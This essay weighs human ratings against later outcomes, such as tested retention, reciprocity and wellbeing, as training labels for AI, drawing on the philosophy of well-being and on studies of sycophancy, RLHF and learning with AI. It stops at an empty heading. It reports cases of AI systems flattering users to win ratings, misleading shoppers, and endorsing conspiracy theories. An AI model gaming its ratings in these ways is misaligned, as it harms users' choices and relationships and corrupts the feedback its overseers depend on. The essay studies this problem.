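# Using later outcomes instead of human ratings to tell genuine friendship and knowledge from hollow versions

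## Genuine goods, hollow versions and the two ways to label them

When no answer key exists, developers mostly train AI systems on opinions about their answers. A person, or now often another AI model, judges what the system produced, and training pushes the system toward whatever earned approval. The alternative is to measure what happens afterwards. For example, a tutoring program would be scored on what its students can still do a month later, regardless of what they thought of the lesson at the time.

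The choice between the two methods matters most for things that have good imitations, such as friendship and knowledge. A flatterer can be as pleasant as a friend, and a copied solution can match word for word one that a student worked out.

### Friendship and knowledge as goods

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, theories of it come in three standard families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that several things make a life go better, including some, typically knowledge and friendship, that are neither pleasant experiences nor satisfied desires.

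The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* explains that "objective" here means only that the items on the list concern facts beyond a person's experiences or desires. Whether someone is physically healthy is one such fact.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, the philosopher Brad Hooker proposes a list of five goods (pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy) and a test for whether something belongs on it. Imagine two possible lives for the same person, as alike as you can make them, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If that life is no better for the person living it, the candidate does not belong on the list. If it is better, we still have to rule out that the candidate only brought some other good along with it. Hooker argues that important knowledge passes this test. It sometimes makes people less happy and sometimes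 harms their friendships, so the life with more knowledge does not necessarily have more of the other goods, and the best explanation of why it is better is the knowledge itself. Knowledge would then have what philosophers call final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its effects.

Hooker gives an extra argument that friendship is a separate good from achievement, since keeping a difficult friend for decades is also an achievement. Hooker argues that each good adds less to a life the more of it the life already has. Someone with many achievements would therefore gain little from one more, but if they had no friends, they would gain hugely from one, so friendship can't be just another achievement.

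All of this rests on intuitions about imagined lives, and a reader who doesn't share them will find little other reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rightly notes that the rival theories also ultimately depend on reflective judgment.

Hooker also follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in ranking broad, explanatory knowledge above narrow, shallow knowledge. Knowing the basic truths of physics is therefore worth more than knowing the batting averages of some middling players from thirty-three years ago. This ranking matters for the student who copies an answer, because the student may end up with a true sentence and no idea why it is true.

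### Hollow versions

A hollow version of a good looks like the good but lacks what makes it valuable. The extreme case in philosophy is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked without your knowing that you were plugged in. You could feel that you had written a great novel, for example, when you hadn't written one. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake.

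A hedonist can answer that our intuitions about the experience machine are misleading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating the thought experiment as a quick refutation. So whether something counts as a hollow version depends partly on one's theory of well-being. If pleasure is all that counts, a flatterer who is as pleasant as a friend and is never found out has taken nothing from his victim. To call the flattery hollow, one has to think that friendship offers something beyond how it feels. Objective-list theorists think so, and desire theorists can usually agree, since most people want a friend and not the impression of one.

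The flatterer is a long-standing example of a hollow friend. Plutarch (1927), in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an ancient essay on telling flatterers from friends, compares him to counterfeit gold, which imitates only the shine of real gold. His pleasant company and praise don't give him away, because friends are also pleasant company and give praise when someone has earned it. Plutarch admits that flattery often outdoes friendship even in favors and courtesies.

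For knowledge, two students might hand in the same correct solution to a problem when one can explain why each step follows from the last and the other copied it. Plato (1914) raises a similar worry about writing in *Phaedrus*. An Egyptian king tells the inventor of letters that his invention will give pupils "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", because they will read a great deal without instruction and so seem to know things they do not.

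### How ratings become a reward

Nobody knows how to write a formula that takes in a conversation and returns "friend" or "flatterer". But people can judge particular cases, and an AI system can learn from their judgments. A label is a verdict of "genuine" or "hollow" on a single case. Developers can use labels to train a system or to score one already trained.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same reason for collecting human judgments of AI answers in general: no one can capture complex human values in a single function, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning those judgments into training. In its basic form it goes like this:

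1. Developers train a language model on example questions and answers, until it replies to requests instead of merely continuing the text.
2. People look at pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use the picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$. They fit the numbers so that, for answers A and B,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

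Equal numbers mean even odds. If A's number is 1 higher, the reward model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%.
3. The first model writes many new answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

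In the last step, the reward model rates the answers, so no person has to read them. As Lambert points out, the answer a person prefers need not be correct, only better than the other one on the screen. If both answers flatter the user, the person still picks one of them.

A rating here is any judgment a person makes of an interaction, during it or just after. Ratings include the picks in step 2, scores from 1 to 5, and thumbs-up clicks in chat applications. (Lambert uses the word more narrowly, for scores on a single answer.) AI models now make a good share of these judgments in place of people, though leading companies still value the human ones highly and the exact mix behind their latest models isn't public.

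The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one actually wants. The score stands in for the rater's opinion, which is itself a proxy for whether the answer did the person any good. Flattery can distort either proxy. AI researchers call the result sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of the truth. Lambert's example comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model answered that this was incredibly powerful.

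Developers can often do without human ratings for mathematics and code, because a program can check whether the answer is right. But that check doesn't show whether the student who received the answer learned anything, and no program can check for goods that people recognize but can't easily define, such as friendship.

### Three outcome markers

An outcome marker is a later measurement used as a sign that the good was present. Like a human rating, it is a proxy for the good. A hindsight rating falls between the two, because a person still gives an opinion but only after the consequences have occurred or, as in *RLHS* (2025), after seeing a simulation of them.

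Plutarch didn't want to rely on later outcomes to judge friends. Hard times do reveal who one's friends are, but by then it is too late to replace the false ones, so he advises testing a friend beforehand, as one would a coin. A late verdict on one friendship can't rescue the person in it, but a developer can still use it as a label to teach a system about other cases.

For knowledge, the obvious marker is tested retention, meaning performance on an unaided test some time after learning. Barcaui ran a randomized trial in which 120 undergraduates studied artificial intelligence, some with ChatGPT as a study aid and some with traditional methods only. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, ScienceAlert reported. The test must be unaided because a student who copied the first time could copy again. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*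 (2026), a study of mathematics practice, therefore measured retention in supervised tests that prohibited AI.

Reciprocal behavior is the corresponding marker for friendship. Suppose a researcher asks two people separately, once a month, what each has done for the other. After six months, the researcher checks whether both people gave help that required sacrifice, such as a loan or a night spent at the hospital. This measures exchange, but reciprocity can also mean that each person recognizes the other as a friend, or that each cares about the other. Two people might trade favors evenly without either of these being true.

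Wellbeing measures are scores for how well a person's life is going. Psychologists usually base them on the person's own answers, in self-reports or daily questionnaires. For example, they might ask someone every evening for a month to rate their satisfaction with their life from 0 to 10, then average the ratings. Some psychologists want to cover more than satisfaction. Martin Seligman has proposed looking at positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

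A wellbeing measure is a less specific marker than the other two, since someone's average might rise because they made a friend or because they got a raise. It is also still an opinion, though about a life rather than an interaction, so the distinction between ratings and outcome markers is less clear than the definitions imply.

### Two questions to ask of a marker

Raising a marker without producing the good is called gaming. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A separate problem is that a marker may not reflect what makes the good valuable in the first place. The two problems are easy to confuse because a very bad marker has both, but a marker can have either one alone.

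Hooker describes a man who is satisfied with his life because he believes that he has enough good friends and knows a lot about science, history and metaphysics. If he is wrong about both the friends and the knowledge, he will still report high life satisfaction when a researcher asks. The score will measure his satisfaction accurately, without anyone having coached him or tried to push it up, but he will lack the friendship and the knowledge. A score can also be low when the good is genuine. Hooker imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years before she sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life. On Hooker's view, the relationship was good for her all along, including in the years when she would have given it a low score.

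Acts of help have the opposite problem. They seem a well-chosen marker of friendship, since friends do help each other, but a flatterer can supply them too. *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, an older English translation of Plutarch's essay, explains that the flatterer is eager to be of service because he has noticed that kindness always accompanies true friendship. He has also noticed that friends criticize each other frankly, so he mixes in a little criticism, as a cook adds a sharp sauce to rich meat.

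## Why a later outcome might say more than a rating

Flatterers can supply acts of help, and a contented man can be wrong about his friends, so outcome markers clearly make mistakes. But a developer who is choosing labels doesn't need a marker that is always right, only one that does better than a rating. The argument that outcomes do better goes roughly like this:

1. A rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, or on how the rater feels at the time.
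2. The system that receives the rating can change both by what it tells the rater.
3. What happens afterwards is harder to change by talking.
4. So what happens afterwards makes a better label.

A later outcome is useful as a label only if it depends on whether the friendship or knowledge was genuine. A coin toss the next morning is immune to flattery, but it would be a useless label because its result has no connection to either. Someone has to check for this dependence separately for each outcome.

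### Ratings and the feeling of learning

When students rate a lesson, they have already learned from it or failed to, but they can't observe this directly and have to go by how the lesson felt. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested how reliable that feeling is.

The experiment took place in introductory physics courses at Harvard over two semesters. In week 12 of each course, students were randomly split between two rooms for two consecutive classes. For the class on static equilibrium, one room got a polished lecture and the other got active learning. The rooms swapped for the class on fluids, so every student had one class of each kind. Both rooms used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students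 first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave the same full solution. At the end of each class, students answered a short survey about how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the slides.

The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on tests after the active class, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower, so their ratings favored the class that taught them less. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.46 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile.

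Deslauriers and colleagues think that students partly mistook smoothness for learning. Students who found the instructor effective reported about half a standard deviation more learning, and once the analysis accounted for this, the type of class made no further difference to how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, students said that by "effective" they mostly meant clear, organized and smooth. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately, which is a problem for training a tutor on beginners' ratings.

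The test came minutes after the class, so this is not evidence about tested retention, and it doesn't show that waiting improves a label. The test did better than the survey because students had to answer physics questions instead of describing themselves. (We also have to assume that answering questions about fluids is closer to understanding fluids than feeling that one has learned a lot. That seems safe for physics. It is much less obvious what would play the same role for friendship.)

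Outside experiments, students also seem to feel that they learn less when they have to do more. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared ordinary courses and found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, versus 77% in classes with little. Researchers have found that the ratings professors receive don't always match how well their students do in later courses.

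Ratings sometimes rise along with test scores, though. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar crossover trial with 146 second-year medical students, using an adapted version of the Harvard survey. The active class again raised test scores, by 0.27 standard deviations, but it also raised students' feeling of learning, by 0.56. This may be because the active classes were gentler. Students had only a minute or two to discuss each question and had done team-based learning the year before.

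The average doesn't show a mismatch among students whose earlier grades were in the top half. Their feeling of learning rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but their test scores rose by only 0.05, too little to distinguish from zero.

So a rating depends on how the rater feels, and that feeling sometimes matches what is good. Whether that is good enough for training depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. If they erred at random, a reward model trained on ratings from thousands of them would average most of the errors out. But a shared taste for smooth explanations doesn't average out, so the reward model will learn it.

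### How the rated system can move the rating

The Harvard lecturers had nothing to gain from their ratings. But if talk alone can raise ratings, an AI system trained on them may well learn to raise them that way.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI rated its answers 0.38 points higher in quality than people whose AI did not flatter them. They also came away 1.08 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who has just become surer of being right will naturally think well of advice that took their side, so the flattery changes the belief that the rating depends on.

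People also pick flattery when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs in random order. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Their usual reasons were that they found it easy to talk to and felt understood by it. People who preferred the challenging AI more often gave its objective advice as a reason.

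First impressions are another source of error. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk every weekday for four weeks to versions of one model that they had made more or less friend-like. On a 100-point scale, people found the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and they never found them clearly more helpful. Developers usually collect ratings from single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing. But they could easily fix this particular error by asking for ratings again a few weeks later.

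Training on ratings does not always produce a flatterer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to believe falsehoods or to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. Such conversations got thumbs-up clicks at a higher rate than the average conversation. But when the researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answers to 360 prompts they had designed to bring out this behavior, it became neither much more common nor much rarer. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. This training may have offset what users' raw clicks would have taught, but it did not make the reward model reliably discourage the behavior.

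### Foresight value and hindsight value

Most of the value of advice comes later, so a rating at the end of the conversation is a forecast. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues formalize this idea in *RLHS* (released in 2025, published in the Findings of ACL 2026) and build a training method on it.

Suppose that the conversation ends at time $k$. The user then acts on the advice, and the user's utility is the sum of what they get at each step, with later steps counting for less:

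$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the user's action, $\theta$ is the user's preferences, and $r$ is the utility the user gets at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $N is the number of steps we look ahead. $EU(s_k, z_k)$ is the expected utility if the world is really in state $s_k$ and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind $z_k$. The state of mind matters because it determines what the user does next, such as which television they buy.

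The foresight value is the utility that the user expects:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

The hindsight value is the utility that a world model expects, where a world model is any model that predicts what the world is like and how it will respond:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W}_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

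The formulas differ only in which beliefs about the world we average over. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs, $b$, which depend on $z_k$, and the chatbot has influenced $z_k$ throughout the conversation. The hindsight value uses beliefs from the world model's internal state, $z^{W}_k$, which the conversation doesn't necessarily affect.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a purchase scores +1 if the set has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot recommends a set that has a 30% chance of being 8K and convinces the shopper that the chance is 95%. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model's 30% estimate is correct, the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. A more persuasive chatbot could make the shopper 99% sure and raise the foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.40. To raise the hindsight value, the chatbot has to get the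 shopper to do something different, such as buying a better television or none at all.

Ideally, evaluators would wait for the real consequences, but that would be slow, and for some kinds of advice it would be wrong to let people suffer them just to collect a label. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. Once the customer decides, the world model generates an outcome, and an evaluator judges the service only after that.

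Training a chatbot on an AI world model's guess about what happens next seems to give it no reason to lie or exaggerate. The world model can make its guess without seeing the conversation, so its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But the world model can still be consistently wrong. If it assumed that every television of a certain brand was 8K, training would favor recommending that brand, and the chatbot would give bad advice without exaggerating.

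In the experiments, using a weaker model to simulate outcomes reduced the benefit only slightly. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended up with a true utility of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. True utility reached 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when the chatbot's own model, roughly ten times smaller, simulated them.

A short proof in the paper shows that if we compare two courses of action by only their first $N$ steps, we can misjudge the difference in their utility by at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest difference possible. After 50 steps, that limit is less than half a percent if $\gamma = 0.9$, but about 60% if $\gamma = 0.99$. A few steps may therefore be enough to judge a purchase, but friendship builds up slowly, and most of what matters about it could come after the evaluator stops looking. The paper's result about human feedback also assumes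 that evaluators who have seen the outcome will tend to prefer whichever course of action is better for the user.

### The shopping study

Liang and colleagues tested the method online with 200 people, each assigned to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before choosing one of three items or leaving with nothing. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

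True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item without the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scores 0.77.

| Measure | Kind of measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | Rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
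| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | Outcome marker | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | Outcome marker | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots look equally good on immediate ratings, but customers of the one trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if none of them had bought anything.

Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation among people who used the other chatbot. We would expect this if immediate ratings are informative about an honest system and become less so once training has pushed the system to raise them.

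This is limited evidence. The feedback that trained both chatbots came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer and the judge. Liang and colleagues compared it with people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is not many, and all were about shopping. The chatbots were also small models from 2024, and participants in the main study read pre-written answers instead of chatting freely.

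More importantly, the task had a right answer that anyone could look up, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody can look up whether a companion is a true friend, and a world model that could simulate whether the companion will turn out to be one would need most of the knowledge that developers lacked.

In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The hindsight-trained chatbot said only a $950 machine had them, although a $770 machine did too. The customer bought the $950 machine and had no unpleasant surprise, since it did have adjustable racks. Seeing how one choice turned out doesn't show what a different choice would have brought. A person who spends years with a pleasant flatterer is in a similar position, since they never meet the friends they might have made instead.

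### Hindsight ratings are still judgments

The dishwasher customer would probably give a good hindsight rating. True utility takes the other machine into account and comes to 0.81, which shows that something went wrong. In the shopping study, the two kinds of measure mostly agreed because the news that buyers received was so simple, but they can easily disagree elsewhere.

Someone giving a hindsight rating no longer has to predict the result, but they still remember the conversation, and may forgive a charming adviser for a bad result or blame an honest one for bad luck. An outcome marker doesn't require anyone to judge the interaction. For example, asking students a month after a course whether they learned a lot gives us a hindsight rating, while giving them problems to solve gives us an outcome marker. The Harvard results suggest that the outcome marker is much more useful, however long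 we wait before asking for the rating.

This distinction is easy to miss in proposals to train on long-term results. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that providers of language models should offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could overrule the model when it disagreed with them. Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth, and ratings of single answers won't capture that effect.

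Anderson and colleagues propose following up with users days or weeks later. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate models, and would train on the answers once someone had validated them. The paper describes three training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, and ranks those that led to less regret or more clarity higher.

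The paper reports no experiment with any of these, so it is best read as a case for trying them. Regret and clarity are also hindsight ratings, since only the user can report them. Progress toward a goal, also on the paper's list, can be an outcome marker if someone other than the user can check it. The easiest option scores single replies again, so its value depends on whether the chosen features predict what happens later. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and also that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive. They reply that developers already optimize for stand-ins such as engagement, which can affect users' lives just as much and which nobody audits.

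### When the later judgment is distorted too

Waiting doesn't help if the AI has changed the person in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues also looked for Claude conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened. In about 50 of these, people had used the AI's drafts or coaching to message romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many immediately regretted it and felt the words weren't their own. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret.

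Thumbs-up rates split the same way, well below average where people had acted against their own values and above average where they had adopted false beliefs. A label based on regret would flag the conversations that led people to act against their values, but approve the ones that left them with false beliefs. The study covered only single conversations, so some people who adopted false beliefs may have regretted it later. But a method that relies on people eventually recognizing a deception will work worst on the most successful deceptions.

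A milder version of the problem appears in a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people. After each session, people who had talked to a flattering AI felt more understood and found the conversation more helpful than those who had talked to a neutral one. But over the three weeks, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people.

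The researchers think the AI made people feel almost as understood as their friends and family did, which made those relationships seem less satisfying by comparison. If they are right, the friendships themselves may not have become any worse. A developer who used satisfaction to label those friendships would then be giving real friends lower ratings because a flattering AI had raised people's expectations.

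Wanting more of something is no more reliable as a sign that it was good. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had used the friend-like versions were keener on AI companionship afterwards, by about 6 points out of 100, even though those versions had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

A chatbot can change some later outcomes by talking, but not others. Telling a buyer that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change its resolution, and persuading a student that they understand fluids won't help them on an unaided test. But regret, satisfaction and the wish to continue all depend on beliefs and standards that the system may have been influencing for weeks. Training on users' reports of these would reward systems for shaping the reports, which is a form of gaming. It makes sense to prefer markers that don't depend on the user's opinion where they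 exist. They exist for much of knowledge, and the nearest equivalent for friendship is what the other person does.

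## Knowledge and tested retention

A test can measure what a student knows without relying on anyone's opinion, but the result depends on which questions are included, how long after the lesson the student takes it, and what help the student has. Two reasonable tests of the same lesson can therefore produce opposite results.

### What different tests measure

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, distinguish performance, which is what someone does during a task with whatever support they have, from learning, which is a lasting change that lets them do it alone later and in new situations. Someone who crams the night before an exam may perform well and remember little afterwards, so even an unaided test can measure performance rather than learning if it comes too soon after studying.

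Researchers often confuse immediate success on tasks with learning. Yan and colleagues criticize a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that set out to measure how AI tools affect "student learning" and reported a large gain of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. They think the gain probably reflects immediate success on tasks. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found a learning gain of only 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. The results varied a lot, depending partly on whether students could still use AI during the test.

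There are at least six things a test can measure:

| Test | What a good score shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance: a task done with AI at hand | The student and the tool can do it together | Whether the student can do any of it alone |
| Immediate recall: unaided questions right after the lesson | The student took something in | Whether it will last |
| Delayed recall: similar questions days or weeks later | The student still has it | Whether the student can use it or say why it is true |
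| Transfer: problems unlike the ones practiced | The student can apply it beyond the examples | Why the method works |
| Use in later study: results in courses that build on this one | It helps the student learn more | How much credit the first lesson deserves, since later teachers and later effort also count |
| Understanding: explaining an answer or finding the flaw in a wrong one | The student can connect the answer to reasons | Whether a different grader would have agreed |

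Tested retention covers any unaided test after a delay, so it can use recall questions, unfamiliar problems or requests for an explanation.

### When the exam misleads too

In the Harvard physics experiment, a short test seemed much more trustworthy than students' feelings. But a much larger study suggests that a test given too early can mislead in the same way as a rating.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. At most universities, students choose their professors and can drop subjects they dislike, which makes it hard to tell what a professor taught them. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. It also requires everyone to take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering, so even a future humanities major who had a bad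 calculus professor must take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

The grades are also unusually easy to compare. All introductory calculus professors followed one syllabus and gave the same exam at the same time. One professor marked question 1 for every student, another marked question 2, and so on. The course had no quizzes or assignments set by individual professors, so a lenient professor couldn't raise their own students' grades.

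For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse students did in introductory calculus than they would have with an average professor. They then made the same estimate for later courses that require calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. In both cases, having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6% of the available points in the calculus course.

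Professors who ranked high for raising calculus results tended to rank low for raising later results. Carrell and West found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. Students' ratings of how effectively the professor had helped them learn had a correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later ones. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth on these ratings and seventh for calculus results.

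A university checking whether its ratings can be trusted would probably compare them with exam results. At the academy, the ratings and the exam favored the same professors, but both were poor guides to what came later. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from their agreement that students could tell when they were learning. A developer who validates thumbs-up clicks against a quiz at the end of each tutoring session could make the same mistake.

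The figure of −0.68 probably overstates the conflict, because it comes from ranking smoothed estimates of each professor's effect. The statistical model's direct estimate of the relationship implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is so uncertain that the true value could be zero or positive. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later results, a weaker claim than that high ratings are a bad sign. However, students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better afterwards, and both differences were statistically significant. I conclude only that the academy could learn little from a good exam result about which professors had taught something useful for later.

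Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors see the exam in advance, so newer ones may teach only what it covers while experienced ones teach more broadly. Students who found calculus easy may also study less for the next course, and those who got a disappointing grade may work harder. This last possibility would be a problem for using later results to judge teaching, since a professor could look good by teaching badly. Random assignment shows that professors affected later results, but not that the effect came from what they taught.

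### AI help and what students keep

A student who uses an AI assistant for half an hour can do well on a task and learn little from it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computer science students 30 minutes for three short programming tasks. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, everyone answered ten open questions about the work without seeing their code, then answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

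Among the 55 students in the analysis, the ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code against 69% for the others. On the questions they scored 41% against 53% right away, and 39% against 52% two days later. Neither group forgot much between the two quizzes, so the gap must have opened while they were working. Taking the assistant away was enough to reveal it. (Answering the questions once is also practice for answering them again, which may have hidden some forgetting.)

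It's less clear that the ChatGPT group learned less programming. The quiz mixed general concepts with details of the students' own solutions, and one question asked them to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. That shows who had paid attention to the code, but a student can forget a line and still know how to write a similar one.

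Supervising a test can matter even more than delaying it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but graph problems require them to read and move a plot on the screen. If students were using AI to skip work, the time they spent learning to solve word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Over eleven quarters, this relative time fell by 26.9% for college students and 31.3% for high-school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders.

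The researchers then looked at a placement test that some students took under supervision and others took alone. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If 60% of students would otherwise have solved a problem, about 53% would now solve it in a supervised test and 74% in an unsupervised one. Someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought that students were learning more.

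The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall of 2% to 44%. But it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones.

The experiments with longer delays seem to contradict each other. In Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower after 45 days. The students had spent two weeks preparing a ten-minute presentation, and only 85 of the 120 came back for the supervised test. Each student was assigned one topic but tested on all of them, so part of the score may be unrelated to what that student prepared. Barcaui plots the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but he didn't test the students at the start of the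 45 days. The curves assume that both groups began at 100%, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Students had up to 35 minutes in a supervised lab to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. Half the rooms allowed AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and AI access added 6.7 points. On a new test a week later, those without AI averaged 49.5%, and AI access added 5.1 points.

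The persistence of the gain is the later advantage divided by the earlier one:

$$\frac{5.1}{6.7} \approx 0.76$$

Measured in points, about 76% of the advantage remained after the week. This doesn't mean that students kept 76% of what they learned, because both groups forgot some of it. The two gains are also too close to tell apart statistically, and in standard deviations they are identical, at 0.27 each, which would make the persistence 100%. The percentages differ because scores on the second test were less spread out, so a smaller gap in points equaled the same number of standard deviations.

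Cheating may also have inflated the figure. Even with supervisors in the room, students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to 2.2 points of the 6.7-point gain. Without cheating, the gain might have been only about 4.5 points, less than the gain a week later.

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) reports an experiment with 123 students who learned about data privacy in supervised lab sessions. On quizzes taken without tools right after the basic task, students who had used ChatGPT or Google did better than students who had used nothing. Three weeks later, on reworded questions, the ChatGPT and Google users did about as well as students who had used an electronic textbook.

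| Study | Delay before the unaided test | Supervision | How students used AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | None, then 48 hours | Lab session; second quiz online | About half pasted in the task and took the solution | 41% v 53%, then 39% v 52% |
| Contractor and Reyes | None, then a week | Study and tests both in a lab | Most often to explain concepts | 6.7 points higher, then 5.1 higher |
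| Akgun and Toker | None, then three weeks | Lab sessions | As the only source for set tasks | Ahead on basic questions, then level with a textbook |
| Barcaui | 45 days | Test only | However they liked, over two weeks | 57.5% v 68.5% |
| *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | Varied | Test only | Not observed | Odds of a correct answer down 25% |

### What could reconcile the results

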